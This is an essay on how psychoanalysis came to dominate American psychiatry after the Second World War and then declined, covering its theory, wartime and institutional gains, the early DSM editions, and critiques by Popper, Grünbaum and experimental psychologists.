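# The long dominance and decline of psychoanalysis in American psychiatry

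## What psychoanalysis was and how it came to lead American psychiatry

Psychoanalysis is both a theory of the mind and a form of treatment by talking. Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, began to develop it in the 1890s and kept revising it until his death in 1939. According to the theory, much of people's distress comes from conflicts they are unaware of. The treatment, which usually takes several sessions a week for years, is meant to make the patient aware of them. Freud's ideas dominated American psychiatry from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, although critics complained that nobody could test the central claims. Within about ten years, psychiatrists who diagnosed by symptoms and treated with drugs had taken over the leadership of the field. Historians still disagree about how much evidence contributed to this change.

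### The theory and the treatment

In Freud's account, people have wishes that conflict with their conscience or their need to be loved. Many of these wishes are sexual or aggressive, and many date from early childhood. For example, a small boy may want his father out of the way but also depend on him. The conflict is unconscious when the person does not know he has the wish. Repression is the mental process that keeps the wish out of awareness. Most of the theory depends on the claim that a repressed wish keeps pressing for an outlet, and that the person feels this pressure as anxiety without knowing its source.

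On this view, a symptom is the outlet in disguise. *Re-evaluating the DSM-I* (Cooper and Blashfield) reprints a passage from the US Army's wartime list of psychiatric diagnoses, whose entry on compulsions gives a good example. A man has an impulse that frightens him. He separates the feeling from the thought it belongs to, and the feeling comes out in a useless repeated act, such as counting or washing his hands. The act symbolically "undoes" the threatening impulse, but it protects him only for a while, so he has to repeat it. The washing may have nothing to do with dirt, and a doctor who only stopped it would leave the conflict unresolved. Two patients who wash their hands all day might have different conflicts. *DSM-III and the Revolution in the Classification of Mental Illness* (Mayes and Horwitz, 2005) explains that psychiatrists who thought this way believed a symptom became meaningful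 only through the patient's own history. Psychoanalysts called this kind of disturbance a neurosis and thought that nearly everyone had one to some degree.

During treatment, the patient lies on a couch and says whatever comes to mind. Sooner or later he falls silent, changes the subject or starts arriving late. The analyst takes this as resistance, an unconscious opposition to what is about to come up. The patient also begins to treat the analyst as he once treated his parents, perhaps with the same fear or wish to please. This carrying-over of old feelings is called transference. From time to time the analyst offers an interpretation, a statement of what the patient's words or behaviour unconsciously mean. If the interpretation is right and the patient can accept it, he should come to recognise the conflict, and the symptom should lose its purpose.

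According to *Psychoanalysis and Psychiatry in America* (Colombo and Michels, 2019), Freud's early treatments lasted a year or less and targeted a specific symptom through the childhood memory that had supposedly caused it. Around 1920, analysts turned to open-ended treatments that lasted several years and attended to the patient's whole character. Because these treatments had no target symptom, there was no obvious point at which anyone could say they had failed.

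Many more patients were treated using Freud's ideas than underwent psychoanalysis. A psychiatrist might see someone once a week for a few months, sitting face to face, and still look for unconscious conflict and watch for transference. Staff at a clinic for difficult children might explain a boy's stealing by his feelings about his mother. This broader practice is called psychodynamic psychiatry, and many accounts of the period don't distinguish it from psychoanalysis proper. Psychoanalysis could be a small part of the mixture. Mitchell Wilson's history, *DSM-III and the transformation of American psychiatry* (1993), describes the organising model of the postwar years as "biopsychosocial", with psychoanalysis as one ingredient alongside sociological thinking and biological knowledge. So when a historian writes that psychoanalysis dominated, the evidence may concern analysts and their patients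 or a much larger group of doctors who had absorbed some of the vocabulary.

### Two kinds of psychiatrist before the war

Freud lectured at Clark University in Massachusetts in 1909 and won some influential American supporters, but for the next thirty years most psychiatrists showed little interest in his ideas. They worked in state mental hospitals. According to the publisher's summary of Grob's *From Asylum to Community*, on the eve of the Second World War these public hospitals employed more than two-thirds of the members of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) and cared for nearly 98 per cent of all institutionalised patients. *Contested Jurisdictions* (Scull, 2011) reports that the number of those patients grew from 150,000 at the turn of the century to 445,000 in 1940. Hospital psychiatrists mostly looked for bodily causes and tried bodily treatments. They induced fevers, put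 patients into comas with insulin, set off convulsions with drugs or electricity, and from the 1930s cut into the frontal lobes of the brain.

A smaller group of psychiatrists worked outside the hospitals with people who were not insane but not quite well either. *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution* (Harrington, 2023) describes how they traced their patients' troubles to bad habits, bad neighbourhoods and bad families, and set up child-guidance centres, outpatient clinics and school programmes in response. By the 1930s many of them had discovered Freud, whose ideas about childhood and fantasy suited that kind of work. Harrington describes the two camps as coexisting uneasily, more or less as equals, while Scull places most of the profession on the biological side. Grob's employment figure supports Scull on numbers, though the outpatient psychiatrists may have had influence out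 of proportion to theirs.

There was also a broad middle. Adolf Meyer, a Swiss immigrant and the most prominent American psychiatrist of the first half of the century, taught that mental illness was a person's reaction to the whole of his biology and circumstances. Ikkos (2023), in *Not doomed*, summarises the sociologist Owen Whooley's judgement of this approach: it helped psychiatrists to get out of the failing asylums, but it lacked rigour in theory and method and ended in an impasse. Psychoanalysis offered what Meyer's approach did not, a definite theory and a definite thing to do with the patient in the room. (Whooley does not think that its scientific foundation was any stronger.)

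The analysts were also organising. According to Ruffalo (2018), in *The Psychoanalytic Tradition in American Psychiatry*, the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsaA), which was separate from the APA and much smaller, began in 1924 to hold its annual meetings in the same city and week as the APA's. It did so for a time in the hope of attracting members, and in the early 1930s it began to lobby the APA for official recognition. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, APsaA set out to rescue European analysts. Many of them joined the New York Psychoanalytic Society, where, Thompson writes, their work influenced American analysis for years. They brought prestige and direct connections to Freud. Freud had shown little interest in academic medicine, but the émigrés and their American colleagues wanted a place in it.

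### The war and what it seemed to show

World War II gave outpatient psychiatrists a chance to gain influence. Large numbers of soldiers broke down, and state-hospital doctors, who were used to treatments such as insulin comas, had little to offer them. William Menninger, who became the army's chief psychiatric consultant, came from the Menninger Clinic in Topeka, Kansas, a psychoanalytically oriented hospital that he ran with his father Charles and his brother Karl. Under his leadership, military psychiatrists treated "combat exhaustion" as a psychological reaction to stress. The number of psychiatrists roughly doubled during the war, from 2,295 to almost 5,000 by Scull's figures, so a large part of the profession trained while this was the army's approach.

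Harrington describes the psychiatrists' treatment as quick psychotherapy and suggestion, often given close to the front so that the men stayed near their units and friends. The reports were glowing, and one that she quotes describes mute men talking, deaf men hearing and paralysed men moving again. The treatment was not psychoanalysis, but results like these probably did more for the standing of psychoanalysis than any argument. They are weak evidence for it, because comparing a man with himself a few days earlier cannot separate the effect of therapy from the effect of rest, food and distance from the shelling. Even if the therapy worked, the success of a few days of reassurance would not show that five sessions a week for four years were worthwhile, or that repressed childhood wishes cause neuroses. Harrington adds that the psychiatrists privately recognised that they had fallen short in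 many ways. Scull's figures for the period after the war suggest the same, with more than 50,000 veterans in Veterans' Administration (VA) hospitals and another half a million former soldiers receiving pensions for psychiatric disabilities.

Still, the public believed these doctors had succeeded, and even the half-million pensions could be taken as a sign that more psychiatrists were needed.

### Organisation and federal money

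In 1946 Menninger and like-minded colleagues formed the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry (GAP). It acted as a pressure group inside the APA, whose upper ranks its members soon dominated, and it also had a programme for the country. Menninger and his allies believed that most social problems began as psychological problems in individuals, so psychiatrists should have something to contribute on crime, poverty, anti-Semitism and the appeal of dictators. In 1948 he asked President Truman for a greeting to the APA's annual meeting. Truman approved a message, which Harrington thinks Menninger probably wrote himself, that called for more "experts in human engineering" and named sanity as the greatest prerequisite for peace.

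GAP's leaders also criticized their competitors' methods. The group's first white paper attacked the "promiscuous and indiscriminate use" of electroshock and accepted the treatment, if at all, only as an addition to a programme centred on psychotherapy. The complaint about overuse may well have been fair, but it also targeted one of the few treatments for which hospital psychiatrists had earned some public credit.

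Federal money followed after Truman signed the National Mental Health Act in 1946. Under the act, the government set up the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) in 1949, with money for research, training and help to the states. Ikkos credits GAP with a major part in its creation. Harrington writes that those who named it chose "mental health" over "mental illness" to signal a task wider than disease. Its first director, Robert Felix, had a background in public health and had become interested in the life stories of drug addicts. In 1952 he put a psychoanalyst, Robert Cohen, in charge of developing the institute's own research, and Cohen included social science and child development as well as psychoanalysis.

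The training money probably mattered most. For the first time, federal funds paid for psychiatric residencies, the years of supervised hospital work in which a young doctor becomes a specialist. The Menninger Clinic was prominent among those who taught these residents in the first years after the war. Psychoanalysts received only about 5 per cent of federal research money, against roughly 60 per cent for clinical psychologists, according to Scull, who relies here on the historian Nathan Hale. But the training money enlarged a profession whose teachers were increasingly analysts or admirers of analysis.

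Medical schools also wanted psychoanalysts as teachers because psychiatrists had long had low status among doctors, and psychoanalytic theories of bodily illness gave them something to discuss with colleagues in other specialties. Franz Alexander, an early émigré who founded a psychoanalytic institute in Chicago, argued in 1941 that asthmatics suffer from an unresolved dependence on their mothers. Edith Kurzweil, reviewing Hale's history for Partisan Review (1996), notes that Alexander's evidence included the patients' frequent dreams of water, caves and enclosed spaces, which he read as symbols of the womb. That reading assumes the theory it is meant to support. But in the 1940s such theories seemed to connect psychiatry with the rest of medicine, and Colombo and Michels compare their role to that of drugs, which later made psychiatry look medical again.

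### How far the dominance went

The clearest change was in where psychiatrists worked. Before the war, according to Grob, more than two in three APA members worked in public mental hospitals. By 1947, according to Harrington, more than half of all American psychiatrists worked in private practice or outpatient clinics, and she calls them the elite half. Mayes and Horwitz, citing Grob, report that only 17 per cent of APA members had any tie to a mental institution in 1957. Harrington gives a similar figure, about 16 per cent, for psychiatrists in state hospitals in 1958. Ruffalo, drawing on the historian Edward Shorter, reports that the share of psychiatrists in private practice rose from 8 per cent in 1917 to 66 per cent in the 1960s.

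These numbers measure a move from the hospital to the office, but a psychiatrist in an office wasn't necessarily a Freudian. Figures on teaching are more direct evidence of psychoanalysis's influence. In 1960, Harrington writes, 95 per cent of medical schools reported teaching psychoanalytic and psychodynamic methods, and virtually every head of a psychiatry department agreed that psychodynamic approaches dominated the field. The first figure doesn't distinguish schools that spent a few weeks on the subject from those that taught little else. The department heads' opinion is perhaps better evidence, since they were in a position to know and not all of them had an interest in saying so.

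It is less certain how many of those heads were themselves analysts. Kirsner, in *Life Among the Analysts*, says that analysts chaired half the departments until the late 1960s, but cites no count. Ruffalo, himself a practising psychoanalyst, claims that analysts held virtually every major academic post by 1960. Scull says that in the mid-1960s almost every department was headed by either an analyst or a "fellow-traveller". These accounts are mostly consistent if around half of the chairs had full analytic training and most of the others sympathised. Ruffalo would then be exaggerating by counting sympathisers as analysts. Even half is a large share for a school of thought that had been marginal in the profession twenty years earlier.

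Kurzweil, reviewing Hale's account, reports that by the mid-1950s many ambitious young psychiatrists felt they would be second-class specialists without analytic training. Psychoanalytic institutes were private schools that trained and certified analysts, and APsaA's institutes admitted almost only physicians. Between 1948 and 1951, the institutes received more than 4,069 applications and turned down 43 per cent, mostly on psychological grounds. Cooper and Blashfield put the APA's membership in 1952 at 7,105. Some people must have applied to the institutes more than once, but the institutes were still attracting a large fraction of the young profession. Kurzweil also reports that 78 per cent of young psychiatrists in the 1950s underwent analysis themselves. She doesn't say whom Hale counted as young, and undergoing analysis is not the same as qualifying as an analyst, so the figure is better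 evidence of enthusiasm than of how many analysts there were.

Most severely ill patients saw little of psychoanalysis. Public mental hospitals still housed 559,000 patients in 1955, about half of them diagnosed with schizophrenia. Few psychiatrists of any school worked there, and many of those who did had come from abroad. New drugs reached these hospitals in the mid-1950s but did not at first weaken the analysts' position. Cooper and Blashfield point out that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* was as likely in the 1950s to publish articles on electroshock and brain surgery as on psychotherapy, and they think "eclectic" describes American psychiatry in that decade better than "psychoanalytic". That seems right about what psychiatrists as a whole did, but it is harder to reconcile with the analysts' role in teaching them and with the wish of the most ambitious to become analysts themselves.

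### One illness, in different amounts

Karl Menninger, William's brother, made the period's boldest claim about mental illness when he argued that there is really only one mental disorder. In every case, he held, a person has failed to adapt to his surroundings. The failure can be slight, as in a neurosis, or severe, as in a psychosis, where the patient loses touch with reality, but no boundary between the two marks where one disease ends and another begins. Menninger therefore thought psychiatrists were wrong to sort patients into separate diseases by their symptoms, as other doctors do. He wanted them to ask "What is behind the symptom?" and find out how each patient came to fail and what the failure meant to him.

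The war had made it plausible that mental illness is a matter of degree. Men whom army doctors had passed as healthy broke down under enough strain, and many of them recovered, which looks more like a difference of degree than like catching a disease. The idea was also generous to patients, since it did not set them apart from everybody else. But it implied that almost everyone is somewhat ill at some time, and it gave no point below which a person doesn't need a psychiatrist. Menninger embraced this consequence, and others came to regret it. Psychiatrists went from specializing in insanity to specializing in the problems of normal life. Mayes and Horwitz describe how dynamic psychiatrists came to treat people who were unhappy with their marriages, their careers or themselves.

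Menninger also saw almost no use for psychiatric diagnosis, because he thought the process of illness was the same in every patient and treatment depended on a personal history that no label could convey. In general medicine, by contrast, doctors use a diagnosis to predict the course of a disease and choose a treatment.

The APA nonetheless published an official list of diagnoses, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), first in 1952 (DSM-I) and again in 1968 (DSM-II). Mayes and Horwitz read both editions as products of the dynamic outlook, in which symptoms reflect some broad underlying condition or a reaction to the difficulties of life. They count 106 diagnoses in the 130 pages of DSM-I and 182 in the 134 pages of DSM-II. The entries were too short for anyone to settle whether a borderline patient had the disorder.

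Historians disagree about whether DSM-I was a psychoanalytic document. Gerald Grob argued in *Origins of DSM-I* (1991) that it mirrored the growing dominance of psychodynamic psychiatry, and Shorter sees psychoanalytic insights guiding both editions. Cooper and Blashfield could identify 29 per cent of the 28-member committee that wrote DSM-I as psychoanalysts. They counted 127 entries in the manual, including some terms that aren't strictly diagnoses. Of these, 44 had definitions that were at least partly psychoanalytic, while 46 came straight from Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who had classed mental disorders as separate diseases by their symptoms and course.

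They also compared the wording of DSM-I with one of its sources, Medical 203, the army's list of psychiatric diagnoses that William Menninger had drawn up during the war. (They date it to 1943, and Shorter dates it to 1945.) Menninger had put reactions to stress and neuroses first and covered organic brain diseases in a single paragraph at the end. The DSM-I committee gave about half of its manual to organic conditions. It borrowed sentences from Menninger but often cut the most Freudian ones. In the entry on compulsions, it removed the account of split-off feelings and symbolic undoing and kept the part about handwashing and counting.

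The committee didn't remove every psychoanalytic idea. Its definition of the neuroses still explains anxiety as a danger signal from "supercharged repressed emotions", and neuroses were among the most common diagnoses of adults in outpatient clinics. Grob and Shorter are right about those pages, but the counts better support Cooper and Blashfield's view that the manual as a whole was a compromise between the schools.

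Analysts took hardly any notice of DSM-I. Between 1954 and 1958, an APsaA committee tried to collect figures on how well psychoanalysis worked for particular conditions, and chose DSM-I to code the patients' diagnoses. It sent every participating analyst a free copy, presumably because few of them owned one. Fewer and fewer analysts returned their forms. Many of those who did left the diagnosis unspecified or gave all their patients the same one, and one popular diagnosis, "pseudoneurotic schizophrenia", wasn't in the manual. The committee then invited APsaA's members to form groups to study the problem of diagnosis. As far as the committee could discover, only one group met, on a single occasion.

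## How the theory dealt with contrary evidence

The analysts who ignored APsaA's questionnaires believed that their patients' responses to interpretations confirmed the theory every working day. From the 1950s on, philosophers of science argued about whether such responses could confirm anything.

### One interpretation in the consulting room

Suppose an analyst has listened to a man for some months and suspects that the birth of a younger brother lies behind his troubles. He tells him so. In an example that Freud gave, the analyst says that the patient once regarded himself as the only possessor of his mother, that another baby then came, that she went away for a time, and that she was never again devoted to him alone. Freud called a statement like this a construction, because the analyst pieces together a part of early life that the patient has forgotten. (He kept "interpretation" for single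 elements such as a slip of the tongue, but the problem of evidence is the same.)

Suppose an analyst suggests to a patient that he disliked his brother. If the patient agrees, the analyst has some reason to think he guessed right. If the patient calls this nonsense and says he always liked his brother, the analyst can attribute the denial to resistance. In fact, an indignant "No" is roughly what the analyst would expect if his guess were correct.

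A well-known scientist, whom Freud did not name, compared the way analysts treated patients' answers to the rule "Heads I win, tails you lose". Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, called the comparison unjust but admitted that a patient's "No" was not usually enough to make an analyst give up an interpretation. He replied that analysts distrusted a "Yes" as well, since a patient might agree without meaning anything by it, or to keep a deeper truth hidden. He considered a "No" worth even less. Now and then it expressed honest disagreement, but far more often it came from resistance, which something other than the interpretation might have provoked. The only safe conclusion from a "No", he thought, was that the interpretation was incomplete.

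Freud put his trust in indirect signs. After a correct construction, the patient produces new memories that extend it. Or he says "I've never thought of that", which Freud translated as an admission that the analyst was right about his unconscious. Or his next remark resembles the construction in some way. To illustrate this, Freud told a story about a colleague who brought in his young wife because she refused to sleep with him. Freud warned her that her refusal might damage her husband's health or break up the marriage. The husband interrupted to say that an Englishman in whom Freud had diagnosed a brain tumour "has died too". Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right about the marriage, as he had been right about the tumour. He allowed that other thoughts had a share in the remark. (A man who has just heard that his own health is in danger might well think of a death.)

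When a patient was dominated by guilt or a need to suffer, Freud took a clear worsening of the patient's condition as a sign that a construction (the analyst's account of a forgotten part of the patient's past) was correct. He held that a wrong construction would leave such a patient unchanged.

Freud also described how an analyst recognizes a wrong construction. The patient seems unaffected and says neither "Yes" nor "No". If nothing further develops, the analyst concludes that he was wrong, and he admits it when he has something better to offer. Thirty years later, the sociologist John Gagnon (1967) reported that analysts commonly believed a wrong construction would have no effect, while a right one would bring up more repressed material.

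The charge of "heads I win, tails you lose" is, in its crude form, unfair to Freud, because he named an outcome that would count against a construction (an analyst's conjecture about the patient's forgotten past). But he also put off judging the construction for as long as the analysis lasted. He compared the analyst to a servant in a farce who answers every objection with "All will become clear in the course of future developments."

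### What a response is worth

A little probability theory makes the charge exact. Before the patient speaks, the analyst has some idea of how likely his construction is to be true. Afterwards he should revise it by this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The fraction is the rate at which patients give a certain response to true constructions, divided by the rate at which they give it to false ones. Suppose patients accept 80 per cent of true constructions and 60 per cent of false ones, perhaps because many of them want to please. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the analyst is right by 80/60, or 1.33, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent.

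On the same figures, patients reject 20 per cent of true constructions and 40 per cent of false ones. A rejection therefore halves the odds that a construction is true, and the analyst's confidence in it should fall from 50 per cent to 33. An analyst who counts acceptance as evidence for a construction must also count rejection as evidence against it.

If an analyst counts both "yes" and "no" as support for a construction, the patient's answer is not evidence for it. Patients always give one answer or the other, whether the construction is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the construction is true stay the same. The analyst could see a thousand patients this way and learn nothing about his constructions, although every case would feel like a success.

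Freud avoided this mistake in 1937. He in effect gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" each a likelihood ratio close to 1, which is consistent, and he asked for better evidence. But how strongly a new memory or a fitting remark supports a construction depends on how often one follows a *false* construction, and Freud gave no figure for this. It could easily be high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient produces twenty associations in an hour and each has a one-in-ten chance of resembling the construction by accident. At least one will then resemble it in 88 per cent of such hours. Even if true constructions always produced a match, finding one would multiply the odds that the construction was true by only 1.14.

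The analyst also influences what the patient reports, a problem known as suggestion. A man whose analyst tells him he was jealous of his baby brother will probably think about his brother that week, and may dream about him. Freud considered the danger of misleading patients "enormously exaggerated" and declared that it had never happened in his practice. It is hard to see how he could have known, since a patient who had adopted a false idea from his analyst might agree with it and then produce memories and dreams that fitted it. Freud accepted these as confirmation.

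Two observations in Freud's own paper should have worried him more than they did. He wrote that quite often patients never recovered the memory but became firmly convinced that the construction was true, and that this did them as much good as remembering. Other patients had unnaturally vivid recollections of details, such as the faces of the people or the furniture in the room, but not of the event itself. Freud supposed that resistance had pushed the real memory onto harmless objects nearby. It seems at least as likely that these patients were imagining a scene he had described to them.

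### Popper's charge

The most famous criticism came from the philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, a lecture he first gave in 1953. As a student in Vienna in 1919, Popper had helped Alfred Adler, a former associate of Freud who traced people's troubles to feelings of inferiority. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably add this case to that experience.

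Karl Popper suspected that Alfred Adler interpreted each of his cases in the light of his theory and then counted it as further support. He thought Freud's followers did the same. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden wish towards something worthwhile. Popper could think of no human behaviour that a Freudian could not explain.

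Popper contrasted psychoanalysis with Einstein's theory of gravitation. Physicists had used Einstein's theory to calculate that starlight passing near the sun should bend by a certain amount. If photographs taken during the eclipse of 1919 had not shown the effect, they would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it, and that a confirmation supports a theory only if the prediction could have failed.

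Karl Popper thought that Freud had seen much of importance, which might one day enter a testable psychology, and he did not claim that psychoanalysis was false. He objected that analysts had no right to call their clinical observations evidence. He asked whether they had ever agreed in advance on what a patient would have to do to refute psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to one particular diagnosis. Freud's "Constructions in Analysis" (1937) does not answer this question. When an analyst drops a failed construction, or conjecture about the patient's forgotten past, the next one is built from the same theory, so no number of failed constructions would count against the theory.

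Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sorts other philosophers' criticisms by whether they blamed the analysts' attitude or the theory's content. Michael Martin complained that analysts would not specify what evidence would count against their theory and tended to explain away whatever critics produced. Ernest Nagel thought the theory was too loosely worded. He argued that one should be able to work out what a theory implies before looking at any data, but that Freud's metaphors made it almost impossible to tell an implication from something a reader happened to associate with the text.

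Frank Cioffi charged that Freud's procedures served to keep contrary evidence from coming to light. According to Cioffi, Freud would state a hypothesis narrowly at first, then broaden and blur it once counterexamples appeared. He would also welcome outside evidence, such as the behaviour of children, until it looked unfavourable, and then insist that only material from an analysis, interpreted by a trained analyst, could settle the matter.

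The theory also had defenders. Wesley Salmon accepted that any single act may be compatible with unconscious hostility towards a father, but denied that every pattern of behaviour is. John Hospers argued that if the theory allows an Oedipus complex (a boy's desire for his mother and rivalry with his father) to show itself in only a finite number of ways, and a man shows none of them, he does not have one. This answers Popper in principle, but in practice somebody would have to list these ways before meeting the patient.

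Imre Lakatos objected that Popper's standard, applied strictly, would disqualify most of physics. Physicists always test a theory together with assumptions about instruments and outside influences, and when a prediction fails they can blame an assumption. This is a good reason not to use falsifiability as a simple test of what is science, but it is a weaker defense of psychoanalysis. A physicist can usually check the suspect assumption separately, while an analyst who blames resistance often has no evidence of it except the patient's disagreement.

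### Grünbaum's two claims

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought Popper had misidentified the fault in psychoanalysis. In his view, Freud did make testable claims, but the evidence for them was poor.

He found Popper's drowning example unconvincing. Some men drown children and others rescue them, so a good psychological theory should be able to explain both. The explanations are suspect only if an analyst may assume repression in one man and sublimation in the other without independent evidence, and Popper had not shown that Freud's theory let analysts make such assumptions more freely than physicists can. One invented example also could not establish that no possible observation would count against the theory.

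Grünbaum also pointed out that Freud stated in 1895 what finding would refute his account of anxiety neurosis, and that in 1897 he gave up the hypothesis that sexual abuse in childhood causes hysteria in adults. The philosopher Clark Glymour cited the case of the Rat Man, an obsessional patient whom Freud wrote about in 1909. Glymour argued that what Freud learned about this man's actual childhood refuted Freud's theory of obsessional neurosis at the time.

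These examples show that Popper overstated his case, but they also show Freud moving toward claims that were harder to test. After 1897 he came to treat many of his patients' accounts of abuse as childhood fantasies. A relative or a document might contradict a report of a real event, but could hardly show that a patient had never had a fantasy.

Grünbaum proposed a test of Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia. If the claim is true, paranoia should become rarer as societies become more tolerant and fewer people repress such wishes. This is a risky prediction, and it doesn't depend on anything said in analysis. If paranoia did not become rarer, analysts could still say that public tolerance had not reached the family, but they would then have to produce evidence about families.

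His second claim was that Freud had not supported his theories properly. To support a claim about causes, Grünbaum insisted, a researcher needs comparison cases. Someone who drinks a lot of coffee for two weeks and loses his cold fits the hypothesis that coffee cures colds. So will thousands of others, since colds go away. The cases mean nothing until somebody looks at people who drank no coffee. In the same way, a thousand neurotics with repressed childhood conflicts would tell us little about the cause of neurosis unless we knew how many healthy people had the same conflicts. (Analysts believed that nearly everyone did, which makes the comparison all the more necessary.)

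Grünbaum also required researchers to settle what follows from a hypothesis before looking at the outcome. This rule applies to Freud's patients who got worse after a correct construction. A patient's deterioration is evidence only if the analyst said beforehand that the patient was ruled by guilt and would deteriorate, not if he discovered the guilt afterward.

In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum (1984) argued that Freud's reasoning would fail even if his clinical observations were sound, and that the observations were themselves suspect because analysts may have induced the responses they observed in patients.

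### The tally argument

Grünbaum thought that Freud had seen the danger of suggestion and had once offered an answer to it. In a lecture of 1917, Freud said that an analyst can resolve a patient's conflicts only with ideas that tally with something real in the patient. Grünbaum called this the tally argument and reconstructed it from two premises:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
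2. A patient cannot overcome his neurosis without that insight.

It follows that when analysis produces a lasting cure, the patient must have gained correct insight, so the analyst's interpretations were right at least on the main points. An analyst might talk a patient into a false belief, but that belief could not cure the patient. Under the second premise, there is no chance of a cure after false interpretations, so a cure would be decisive evidence for the interpretations that led to it.

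The reasoning is valid, but its premises together imply that no neurosis ever clears up by itself and that no rival treatment can cure one. Grünbaum argued that both implications are false. If some neurotics recover without treatment, or after a treatment that gives no insight into childhood, then insight is not necessary for recovery, and a cure no longer shows that the analyst was right. This objection would hold even if every analysed patient had recovered, because the interpretations might still all have been wrong.

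According to Richardson in *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, the classic charge against Freudian theory is that one can explain the treatment's success without repression or insight. A patient might improve because he has an attentive listener several times a week, because he has good reason to hope, or simply because four years have passed. Freud's 1937 remark about conviction adds to the difficulty. If firm belief in a construction helps as much as a recovered memory, firm belief in a false construction might help too.

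### Answers to Grünbaum

Richard Wollheim, a philosopher sympathetic to psychoanalysis, and Allen Esterson, who was hostile to it, both denied that Freud had ever relied on the tally argument. Derksen, in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, argues that it is less central to Freud than Grünbaum claimed, and that if it showed methodological sophistication, it would show the same of modern evangelists. This reading of Freud may be correct, but without the tally argument his theory still needs an answer to the problem of suggestion, and it isn't enough for him to assure readers that suggestion never happened in his practice.

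The analyst W. W. Meissner objected that Grünbaum's standard of proof would rule out every kind of psychological knowledge. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and James Hopkins made the related argument that we understand people's motives from the inside, and that the methods Grünbaum demanded do not suit that kind of understanding. These objections have some merit. If a man leaves a party early after his former wife arrives, his friends can work out why without a control group, and an analyst may be doing the same thing with less obvious motives. But the friends can ask the man, and they have known him in other situations. An analyst who infers that a patient had a certain wish at the age of four has much less to check the inference against. And the claim that such wishes make people ill is a general claim about causes, which is the kind of claim comparison groups are meant to test.

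The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had earlier defended psychoanalysis differently, arguing that it was a form of self-reflection rather than a natural science, and that an interpretation was valid only if the patient recognised himself in it. Grünbaum replied that Freud had claimed throughout his life that his clinical theory was scientific. Habermas's test also relies on the patient's judgement of an interpretation, but Freud refused to take a patient's "Yes" at face value.

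In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum complained that Nagel and Wollheim had overlooked the core of his argument. He wrote that, leaving aside possible new tests, the evidence Freud presented does not support the central claims of the theory of repression. He noted that Wollheim himself hoped for future tests outside the consulting room, which suggests that the evidence from inside it was not enough.

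Grünbaum persuaded neither the analysts nor Popper, who continued to deny that psychoanalysis could yield testable predictions. Popper did so in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which in 1986 printed a summary of Grünbaum's book with 39 reviews for and against it, by the count of the psychiatry website POL.it. The timing suggests that philosophers' arguments did not end the dominance of psychoanalysis. Analysts led the profession for well over a decade after Popper's lecture was published in 1957, and Grünbaum's book appeared four years after the APA had adopted DSM-III.

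### Tests of separate claims

Psychologists had meanwhile been testing parts of the theory in laboratories and surveys, with little encouragement from Freud. According to TAP Magazine's *Revisiting Freud's "Discrediting"*, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig wrote to him that experiments had confirmed his ideas about repression, and Freud answered that such tests were superfluous because he had enough evidence of his own. Fear of the results can't have been his reason, since they supported him. But if he thought favorable experiments added nothing, unfavorable ones would probably not have changed his mind.

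The psychologists Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg wrote the fullest reviews of this work, the first in the 1970s and the second in *Freud scientifically reappraised* (Fisher and Greenberg, 1996). They treated Freud's work as a collection of "mini-theories", judged each one separately, and found that some had held up and others had not.

Freud noticed that orderliness, stinginess and stubbornness go together in the same people. He called this combination the "anal" character and traced it to conflicts over toilet training. Studies that measured the traits supported the grouping fairly well, but Fisher and Greenberg found few reliable links between how parents toilet-trained a child and what the child was like as an adult.

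Studies gave some support to Freud's idea that children feel rivalry towards the parent of their own sex, which is part of his theory of the Oedipus complex. Freud also held that a boy gives up this rivalry out of fear of his father and comes to model himself on him. But boys seemed to model themselves most on fathers who were warm to them, which is close to the opposite of what Freud's explanation implies. The reviewers also found little support for his claim that the dream we remember disguises a hidden wish, although dreams do reflect people's waking concerns. Grünbaum argued in 1993 that the dream theory was fundamentally false.

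Repression mattered more than any of these, because Freud's account of neurosis depended on it. In a typical experiment, people fail at some tasks and succeed at others, and the researcher checks whether they forget the failures. Sometimes they do, but embarrassed people may pay less attention, and ordinary forgetting can produce the same result. In 1990 the psychologist David Holmes reviewed sixty years of such work and concluded that no controlled study had demonstrated repression. Analysts could fairly answer that failing at a puzzle is a poor imitation of a childhood trauma. That answer defends the theory against the unfavourable experiments, but it also means that the favourable ones, including Rosenzweig's, do not support it.

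Reviewers of this evidence disagree about how much of Freud's theory it supports. Fisher and Greenberg, like the British psychologist Paul Kline, thought that a good deal of the theory had survived, while Hans Eysenck, also a British psychologist, thought that almost none of it had. They disagree partly about which ideas count as Freud's. The psychologist John Kihlstrom points out in *Evaluating Freud* that the theory looks true when stated in its most general terms, but is then hardly distinguishable from other psychological theories. For example, the idea that much of mental life goes on outside awareness is well supported, but it is also accepted by other psychologists, most of whom don't use the idea of the Oedipus complex.

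Nobody found a way to test some of Freud's ideas. He described the mind as a system that stores and discharges quantities of psychic energy, and Habermas observed that no experimenter had ever tested a statement about those quantities. Popper thought that the id, the ego and the superego, Freud's three divisions of the mind, had no stronger claim to be science than Homer's stories about Olympus. Freud regarded this part of his work as speculative and was prepared to give it up if necessary.

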